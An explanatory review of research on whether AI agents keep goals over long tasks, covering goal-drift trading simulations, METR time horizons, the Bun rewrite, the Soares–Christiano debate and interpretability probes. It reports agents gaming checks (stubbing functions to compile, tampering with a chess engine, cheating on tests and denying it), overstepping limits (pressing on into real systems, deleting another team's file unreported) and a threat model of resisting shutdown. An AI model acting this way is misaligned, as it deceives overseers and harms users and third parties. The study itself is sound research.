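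The researchers conclude that agents tend to repeat the actions in their record. An agent that has held oil companies for 32 quarters will most naturally go on holding them. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Random strings are also a crude substitute for a rival goal, because an agent that copies them stops using its tools and gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any goal.

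GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks after its own growth phase, but it sometimes did after GPT-4o mini's. Again, most of these differences were not significant.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, pursued this result with newer models. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o-mini for comparison. They ran the Gemini and Claude models both with and without a stage of reasoning before each reply. Each trading experiment used ten runs, and the score depended on what the agent held at the time:

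drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total money

A portfolio scores 0 if it fits the goal entirely, 0.5 if it is evenly split and 1 if it contradicts the goal entirely. An agent that corrects a mistake can return to a score of 0.

Under the original kind of pressure, with the goal of maximising profits, only GPT-4o-mini drifted. All the newer models' drift scores stayed at or very near 0 for 30 quarters. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued to drift, and generally drifted further. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to investing for profit.

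The researchers also reversed the subgoal experiment, so the agent had to cut emissions first and then switch to profit. On their own, the newer models consistently noticed when to switch, and most then stayed close to the goal, though Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. In the harder version, a newer model took over after GPT-4o-mini had managed the fund through 32 quarters of cutting emissions and ten more in which it should have pursued profit. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently got back to 0 within ten quarters. The others typically invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks.

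This handover resembles situations that can arise in real use. An agent receives text written by another model in the same form as its own earlier replies. Much the same situation arises when a company upgrades its agent halfway through a job or has several agents pass work along. An agent working alone can also end up in this situation, because a bad early choice becomes part of the record it reads before every later choice.

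GPT-5.1 might have resisted drift because it gives its original instructions priority over anything that comes later. To test this, Menon and colleagues gave models a profit goal in the instructions, then a user message telling them to cut emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B was the next most likely to keep to them, even though it had taken on drift so readily. The Gemini models nearly always followed the user. Respect for instructions may help explain GPT-5.1's steadiness, but it doesn't explain the pattern of drift across models.

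Results from a simulated emergency department, with five runs per experiment, were more encouraging but harder to interpret. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were, while reports of deaths came in. Its drift score was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the maximum possible number. Most of the newer models kept to the rule, and they recovered from GPT-4o-mini's record much better than in the trading simulation. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. But a model that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front may have decided to break the rule rather than lost track of it, and the score counts both as drift.

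### Tasks that take a person a week

The models in both studies are a year or more old, and no simulation lasted more than 74 steps. For longer work by newer models, the best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The researchers pay skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes, which can be written as

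P(success on a task that takes a person time t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here h is the agent's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h were 8 hours and b were 1, the agent would succeed at 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and a third of sixteen-hour ones. A task's length is the time it takes a human. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for eight hours.

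Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, had one of about 12. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the models could already do most of the shorter ones. METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new estimates on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

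The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But if those times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour estimate could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) adds that equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

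What this implies about goals depends on what makes a task long. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a thousand-hour task. An agent with a one in a thousand chance of permanently losing its way at each step would get through a thousand steps only 37 per cent of the time. To complete such tasks regularly, an agent must either lose its way very rarely or recover when it does.

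Losing the goal may not be the usual reason agents fail, though. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had mostly failed by losing the goal at random, we would expect mixed results on nearly all the tasks. It probably lacked the skill for the tasks it always failed.

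Most of these tasks also have results that a computer can check. METR's November update included some that call for judgement, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. An agent can keep working towards a result like this with little indication of whether it is getting closer.

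### Eleven days on Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of one very long job. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many kinds of memory error. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude working at once did this in 11 days, for around $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. His account is not independent, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. However, Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which supports Sumner's statement that the company already relies on the new version.

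The agents kept working despite many setbacks. They translated 1,448 files, none of which worked at first, and then dealt with about 16,000 compilation errors. When the full test suite first ran, 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 failed, and eventually every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

But no single agent pursued the goal for the full 11 days. Sumner organised the work into about 50 loops. In a typical one, an agent took an item from a list, two others checked its work for faults and another applied the corrections. An agent repairing one part of the program only had to keep track of that repair, because the list of remaining errors recorded what else needed to be done. By METR's standard, translating the files was closer to 1,448 short tasks than to one long one. Getting the tests to pass was more like one long task, because the program couldn't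 be tested until it compiled and started.

Sumner chose the goal and the approach, spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files before starting on the rest, and watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. This supervision mattered because, when the task was to get everything to compile, the agents began to replace faulty functions with empty stand-ins. That removes the errors, but the program no longer does what it is supposed to do. Like the trading agent that held on to its polluting stocks, they pursued a subgoal at the expense of the goal. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

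The tests defined success. They contained more than a million checks, and because they were written in a different language from Bun, they applied to the new version unchanged. They didn't catch everything, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one of them, an agent had set a size to 64 as a temporary value and commented that a later phase would supply the proper one, but none did. The program could then handle only about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects hit the limit. We would call this forgetting in a person. The comment recorded the intention, but the task wasn't on any list that would have led an agent back to it.

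### Working out the goal first

Sumner's agents always had a statement of what to do next. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported scores of 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard setup. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent.

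These agents are still given a broad goal, to win, but they have to work out what counts as winning and drop a wrong guess when the game contradicts it. An agent that persisted with its first guess would do badly. The scores don't separate discovering the goal from discovering the rules, so we can't tell which held the earlier models back. The two setups' scores also differed by almost 30 points, so the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

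### Carrying on past the warning signs

A model can also persist with a task when it should stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were running without the usual safeguards against misuse, as is standard in such tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models saw evidence that the systems were real, but discounted it and continued with the task. Anthropic judged this reckless but found no attempt to conceal it. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious.

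These runs would score extremely well on a measure of goal drift. The trading agent did well by ignoring messages that conflicted with its instructions, and these models did much the same. But the trading agent's instructions remained valid throughout, whereas the security tests were acceptable only because the systems were supposed to be simulated. Once there was good evidence that the systems were real, a sensible person would have stopped and asked.

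Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In people, motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because it is convenient, and concluding that nothing was real did allow the models to continue the task. But they had also read in their instructions that nothing was real. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same instructions and evidence, but a task it could finish whether or not the systems were real. If it then recognised that the systems were real, the original task had probably been distorting the models' judgement.

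### A maintained goal or a repeated sentence?

An agent's instructions stay in its prompt, and agents often restate them before they act, so some of their steadiness might come from this repetition. This needn't count against them, since people also use notes to stay on track. The important test is whether the goal still determines what the agent does when the rest of its context favors a different action.

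A model can state a goal without acting on it. At the end of the subgoal experiments, Arike and colleagues asked each model what goal it was following, and the answers mostly matched the behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini usually did when it had been under pressure. But in one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku described both phases of its instructions correctly and then said it was now investing purely for returns. In another transcript, an agent presented its plan as a way to keep reducing emissions and tried to spend half its money on two oil companies. In a similar example from Menon and colleagues, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its only objective and picked out two weak clean stocks as prime candidates for sale, but kept them because nobody had ordered it to sell.

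Restating the goal can still help. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for its goal at the end of one run, it stated the goal, decided to check the portfolio against it and recommended selling two heavily polluting stocks that it had left alone until then.

Resisting pressure for 30 quarters is fairly weak evidence of a maintained goal, because an agent that buys the right stocks in the first quarter can pass by repeating itself. The subgoal experiment is a better test because repetition gives the wrong answer. Continuing GPT-4o-mini's record, which GPT-5.1 did successfully, is also a better test. METR's longest tasks and ARC-AGI-3 are also hard to pass by repeating the instructions, because the agent has to act on things the instructions don't contain. In the Bun project, the goal that lasted 11 days belonged to the agents, lists, tests and engineer as a whole. The security incidents are ambiguous,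 because the text repeated at the top of the record included both the task and the false statement.

Menon and colleagues also ran an experiment that removed the original goal from the instructions. Each model spent 15 quarters maximising profits, and then the researchers rewrote the instructions at the top of the record, without announcing it, to call for cutting emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched too when it reasoned first, and in one run it exclaimed that it had been doing the complete opposite of its mandate. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept maximising profits.

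The models that didn't switch still had the record of 15 quarters of profitable purchases in their text, and they were probably showing the same tendency to repeat it rather than keeping to the original goal. The models that switched were following the new sentence. Neither response shows a model keeping to a goal that had disappeared from its text altogether.

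## Does a model that completes long tasks want anything of its own?

The agents that stayed on course through long tasks had written goals, and several changed course as soon as someone rewrote those goals. They seem to have pursued only the goals they were given. But some researchers think that any system able to finish a long and difficult task must want something, and that what it wants may differ from its instructions. Nate Soares argued for this in a short essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, disputed it in the discussion that followed.

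### Why a long task might need a want

In 2023, language models did badly at large engineering projects and didn't seem to want much. Soares claimed these were more or less the same fact.

His argument starts from the size of the world, which makes it impractical to plan for everything in advance. Suppose a biologist asks for a complete plan of 20 experiments before the first one begins, and each experiment could turn out in three ways. The plan needs a branch for every possible sequence of results, which comes to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A surprising result may also force the biologist to rethink the whole problem, and the planner would have to do that rethinking in advance for billions of sequences that never occur. It takes far less work to run one experiment, look at the result and then think. Even chess is too complicated for a machine to work out all its moves before the game starts.

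A system that completes long tasks has to keep working out its next step as events unfold, while still aiming at the same result. If it switched to a new goal at every obstacle, it would rarely achieve the original one. Soares says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. A blender that fetched its own apples would qualify. He makes no claim about feelings, and he allows that a system can want things to a greater or lesser degree.

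So far, this sense of wanting is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence, and it is hard to object to. The choir's agent wanted a room in this sense.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the result a system aims at need not be the one its developers trained it for or the one a user asked for. He compares this to human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, and people who pursued these things then tended to leave more descendants. Aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to spread their genes, but humans later invented birth control and went on enjoying the meals and the friends. Training might likewise leave a model with various wants that agree with the developers' goal during training but conflict with it later. By then, the developers would have built a system that is very good at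 getting around obstacles, and it would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

The analogy shows that this could happen, but not how likely it is. It also makes the mismatch look harder to notice than it was. An Egyptian papyrus from around 1850 BC contains recipes for contraceptives, so attentive aliens could have noticed the mismatch long before the pill. Developers can also change a system's surroundings to see which result it pursues, which the aliens didn't do.

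### Good at finding X without wanting X

Christiano argues that a system's skill at identifying which action would produce the most X doesn't show that it wants X. The system may be just as good at identifying which action would produce the most Y, in which case its skill is a general ability to work out the consequences of actions. Similarly, a travel agent can plan an excellent beach holiday for one customer and an excellent skiing holiday for another without wanting to go on either.

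A participant who sided with Soares answered that a want that changes with the prompt is still a want. Christiano is willing to use the word that way, but he points out that people can then change what a system wants by writing a different prompt. The usual arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people can't control or test for. Christiano thinks Soares's readers are likely to accept that agents want things in the first, weaker sense and then draw conclusions that require the second.

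This seems right, because the argument from long tasks shows only that an agent must keep aiming at some result while it works. A goal that someone else gave it is enough for that, so the argument doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own.

Another participant asked why the re-aiming has to happen inside the model. Ordinary software could query the model at every step for the best next action, much as a manager keeps redirecting an employee who thinks only about today. A company can spend ten years building a bridge this way, even though many of its staff care only about the current shift. Someone objected that employees do want something, since they want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. That is true, but it supports the original point, because pleasing the boss is a different aim from building the bridge.

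The participant who raised the example of companies applied it to training. If developers trained a model for a six-month project by having a reviewer score how useful each hour's work looked, the model might come to want the reviewer's approval and have no interest in how the project ends. It could still do very good work if the reviewer was a good judge.

Christiano's own forecast is similar. He agrees that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but doubts that the length of the task matters much. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different situations is likely to want reward itself, or something that regularly accompanied reward in training. He expects this tendency to grow as models become more competent, and says every newly trained model provides evidence about it.

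### Neutral until prompted

A related view is that a language model has no preference between goals until a prompt supplies one. A calculator is a simple example. It reliably returns the right sum, but it doesn't favour one state of the world over another. If a thief uses it to plan how to hide missing money, the thief and the calculator together have a goal, but the calculator itself is still neutral. On this view, a model has only conditional preferences. If the prompt asks for a room with a piano, the model prefers steps that lead to one, but without the request it has no goal of its own.

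The view that a model wants nothing of its own fits prediction training best, because a network that learns to continue every kind of document has to predict the writing of butchers and vegetarians equally well. It fits less well once developers reward a model for reaching distant results, since that strengthens whatever in the model produced them. Its defenders also accept that a system built on a neutral model may not be neutral, because a prompt alone can be enough to turn the model into an agent with a goal.

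In the discussion of Soares's essay, the participant who compared agents to companies said this reassurance held for the agents of 2023 because people had built the re-aiming into the prompts and the scaffold, where anyone could inspect it. The participant added that it would no longer hold if developers did a great deal of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from that. Developers have since gone a long way in this direction with models such as GLM-5, so the neutral view needs new evidence even if it was correct in 2023.

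### What each view predicts

The table below is a reconstruction, since none of the participants set out their predictions side by side. The first column combines Soares's two claims, because a goal given to the model would be enough to satisfy the first.

| Situation | Long tasks bring wants of their own (Soares) | Training brings a want for reward (Christiano) | The model is neutral until prompted |
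|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the given goal | Some other aim stays the same | The model takes up the new task and still seeks whatever scores well | Everything changes with the prompt |
| The model may choose its own goal | It returns to the same results | It chooses whatever brings signs of success | Its choices follow the details of the prompt |
| Cheating would pass the check | It depends on what the model wants | The model cheats, even if the user would object | The model cheats only if it reads the task as allowing this |

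One participant gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that matched a randomly chosen novel from an American bookshop in blind comparisons, and an 85 per cent chance that, if so, models as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. The participants could not agree on how to tell whether a model was tool-like, and another participant said this was almost the whole disagreement.

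### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

A system with wants of its own should have consistent preferences. If it prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a kettle, it should prefer the parrot to the kettle. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for this kind of consistency. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and had it answer "A" or "B" for the one it preferred.

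Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers treated the value of each outcome x as a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions became more accurate as the models became larger.

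They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

Some outcomes are worth having only because of what they lead to, and the larger models' preferences reflected this too. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. One starting point might give a 70 per cent chance of the good ending and the other only 20 per cent. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one nothing, the starting points should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' preferences fitted this kind of calculation better. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the result was not just due to a flexible formula.

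Nobody wrote these preferences into the prompt, so they are a problem for the strictest version of the neutral view. Mazeika and colleagues fitted values to some of a model's choices and used them to predict choices they had left out. Those predictions would have failed if the model had no stable preferences. This answers the common objection that some set of values can be fitted to any behaviour, which is true only when the values are fitted afterwards to a complete record.

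A more serious limit is that the answers are stated preferences, and a model that says it would prefer a parrot has done nothing to get one. Stated choices can carry over into action, as they did for the model that Jaipersaud and Creager tested, but this has to be checked each time. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards checking it by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a Boston museum, though the fire was imaginary and the models still only had to give an answer. The largest models named the painting they had ranked highest just over 60 per cent of the time. That is well above what guessing among many paintings would achieve, but the ranking still leaves many choices unexplained.

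The method also hides one kind of inconsistency, because the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answers "A" would pick the parrot when the parrot comes first and the kettle when the kettle comes first. Its combined figure would be 50 per cent, so it would appear to have no preference, even though it has a strong habit of choosing the first option. Larger models were more decisive and more consistent across the two orders, so this matters less for them.

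It is also unclear which answers show what a model prefers. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Both the choices and the denial are answers to questions, and neither shows what GPT-4o would do if lives depended on it, so the choices do not necessarily reveal a real preference that the denial conceals.

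The evidence for Soares's second claim is mixed. Larger models tended to give low ratings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, as one would expect of a system that wants to keep its aims. But Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes, and larger models were also strongly opposed to gaining power by force. The results don't test the link Soares proposed between wanting and long tasks, because the models only answered short questions. Models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge were more consistent. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, which the researchers suspect is because their training texts overlap. That suggests the preferences come from those texts. When the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations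 not covered in the training.

### Choosing which potion to brew

Pursuing a goal takes more work than answering "A" or "B". In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose a goal and then try to reach it. The player is an apprentice alchemist who picks one of six potions to brew and selects ingredients in order. The game then shows a full or an empty flask. Some recipes have two ingredients and others four, and a few share hidden parts, so learning one helps with another. After a short practice, each player freely chose a potion 144 times, then took a surprise test on all the recipes.

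The researchers compared 175 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. Each model played 50 games. The people had nothing to gain from learning the recipes and didn't know about the test, but most explored. They gradually worked out the potions, spread their choices widely and then cycled through the recipes, as if rehearsing. They brewed the right potion in 40 per cent of the free rounds and 64 per cent of the test rounds.

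GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people in the free rounds, but their success rate dropped sharply in the test because they had found a potion they could make and kept making it. They also favoured the easy recipes, even though nobody had offered them points for filling flasks. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to collect good results.

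This appears to be what Christiano's view predicts, since a player who wanted signs of success would stay with a secure recipe, while one who wanted to learn would move on. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also preferred to repeat its last choice of potion, even though it brewed badly throughout, so steady success can't explain its preference. It may have had the tendency that Arike and colleagues found in their trading agents, which repeated the actions already in their records. That tendency could also explain part of GPT-5's behaviour.

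Most of the models leaned towards whichever potion came first in the list, though GPT-5 and the people did not, and Qwen3 preferred later ones. A system that wanted a particular potion would look for it wherever it appeared in the list. This part of the result favours the neutral view, or at least the view that the models had no want strong enough to outweigh a potion's place in the list.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, chose easy potions about as often as people did, rotated through the recipes and scored almost perfectly on the test. When the researchers had it reason step by step, it repeated itself less than people did. It may have wanted to master the recipes, or interpreted the game as a request to do so. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated training might produce human-like choices like these.

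The models' habits were fairly stable. Fifty games by one model were more alike than games by different people. Telling Gemini and GPT-5 to act as student participants had small and uneven effects, and the overall conclusions held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words. So each model has its own habits of choosing, but it isn't yet clear that these reflect a goal. To find out, the researchers could have made the potion a model made most often stop working, and seen whether the model found another easy success or kept pouring the same ingredients.

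Even here, somebody asks the model to choose and offers it six options. Leaving an agent running with its tools and no task would reveal more. The agent would still need a prompt, though, and even "do whatever you like" may lead it to write an essay about freedom. One session in which it wrote poems or tidied its files would therefore prove little. The evidence would be much stronger if the agent returned to the same result under differently worded prompts and with different tools, and found another route whenever somebody blocked the usual one.

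### Cheating to pass the check

Christiano's view can be tested most directly on tasks where an agent can score well without producing the requested result. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a cheating rate for ordinary tasks, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each model attempted every scenario five times, for about 125 runs per model (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

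| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With so few runs, the small differences between models mean little, though the large ones are real enough. A rate of 0.8 per cent is about one run in 125, and the approximate 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If models wanted high scores more as they became more competent, the strongest should cheat most. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, are near the top of the table, among the models that cheat least. Perhaps their developers trained them not to cheat. If so, training can remove or at least restrain any want for a high score. We can't tell from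 the figures whether a model has no such want or has it and holds back.

They also don't show why the agents cheated. Gray Swan counts several things as cheating, and Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent may have been pursuing a high score, but it would have done the same if it had taken "free up space" literally and considered nothing else.

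A well-known chess experiment by Palisade Research has the same ambiguity. The researchers told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. Philip Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The older o1-preview tried to tamper in 36 per cent of 123 runs. Ward thinks the models pursued the objective they had been given in a way nobody meant to allow. That may be right, but most people who want to win at chess want to win by playing, and a model trained on so much text about chess has presumably learned this.

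A researcher can separate the two explanations by telling the model plainly that the shortcut doesn't count, while leaving the check open to being fooled by it. A model that had misread the task should then stop using the shortcut, while one that wants to pass the check should continue. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is a set of programming tasks designed for this purpose. Each task contains a planted loophole, so software can detect its use without human judgement, and the prompts vary in how much they reveal about it. The benchmark also includes loopholes that the prompt's warning doesn't cover. These matter most, because a model that avoids only the tricks it has been warned about may not have understood what the user wants.

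The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. An agent that believed it had done what the user wanted would have no reason to deny how it did it. The denials suggest that the models could tell the user would object, at least when they were asked about it, though they may not have recognised this while working. The denials might also be a tendency left over from training, if reviewers gave better scores to answers that reported work done without shortcuts.

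The largest experiments on cheating do not fit either explanation neatly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports these 17 experiments, which used six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. It is easy to understand a literal reading of those instructions, because they come close to saying that only the tests matter. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone.

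A standing want to pass the tests could explain this jump if the agents had simply not thought of cheating until they saw it done. It could also explain why 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of the others. But Vaid also ran a version that changed only the label on the cheat, and most agents copied it even when it was marked as rejected. A rejected cheat is no use to an agent that wants its work accepted, so the copying looks more like the rat's habit. The label made some difference, since nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The agents seem to have responded strongly to what their teammates did and somewhat to whether cheating would work.

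Cheating may not be the most common way agents depart from their instructions in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 1,566 as overeagerness and 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may be quicker to notice an unwanted change than a faked test result, so the seven-to-one ratio is only a rough guide. But an agent that does more than the user asked is hardly reading its instructions too literally, and it needn't be trying to deceive anyone.

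Overeagerness could be one of the correlates of reward that Christiano had in mind. In training, an extra repair might sometimes have turned a failure into a pass, while an unnecessary one seldom reduced the reward. An agent trained this way might want the program to work as well as possible, or it might just have a habit of making changes. To find out, a researcher could tell the agent that another system will undo every change outside the assigned file before anyone runs the program. If the agent understood this and still made such changes, that would suggest it was acting out of habit.

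## Is the goal represented inside the model?

Behaviour often doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing a goal or just following a habit. It can also hide a goal, because an agent that misperceives its situation will act oddly even if it wants the right thing. Suppose the choir's agent turns down the arts centre after misreading "holds 40" as "holds 14". It still wants a room for 30 singers, but an observer who sees it reject a suitable room may conclude that it didn't care about the size. The observer could make sense of the refusal by finding out what size the network had registered.

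Researchers can look for a representation of a goal, at least in models whose weights are public, because a computer can record every number the network calculates. It is hard to work out what those numbers mean and which of them matter.

### Reading the activity and replacing it

As a network processes a prompt, it calculates a list of numbers for each token and revises the list in a series of steps, or layers. These numbers are the network's internal activity. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI with public weights, each list has 2,880 numbers.

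A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from this activity. For example, they might record the activity for thousands of booking requests, label each request by whether it asks for a piano, and train the probe on most of them. If the probe then labels the remaining requests correctly, the activity contains that information.

Even if a probe can read a goal from a network's activity, the network may not use that information. A driver's sunburnt left arm shows which side of the road she drives on, but it doesn't steer the car. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, though writing them takes no planning. A powerful probe may also compute the answer from other information in the activity, even if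 the network never does.

*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two prompts, perhaps one that asks for a room with a piano and one that asks for a room with an organ. They then rerun the first prompt and overwrite part of the network's activity with the matching part from the second. If the agent now looks for an organ, that part of the activity helps determine what it does. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

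### An Othello board with nobody trying to win

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) combined probes with edits to a network's activity in an early and influential experiment, *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small network on 20 million games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board and flip their opponent's. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as E6, with no board or rules, and the network learned to predict which square came next. Its top prediction broke the rules 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers left out every training game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, the network still broke the rules only 0.02 per cent of the time on complete test games, so it hadn't simply memorised its training games.

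A probe classified each square as empty, black or white from the network's activity. At the best layer, it was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so its accuracy came partly from what the network had learned in training. This probe could detect complicated patterns. A simpler, linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, did badly, although Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found a way to read the board with a linear probe too.

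Li and colleagues then adjusted the activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour, and checked whether the network's predictions fitted the altered board. Judged against that board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in a real game. The researchers had to edit five layers in turn, because later layers would otherwise have picked up the old board from activity the edit had missed.

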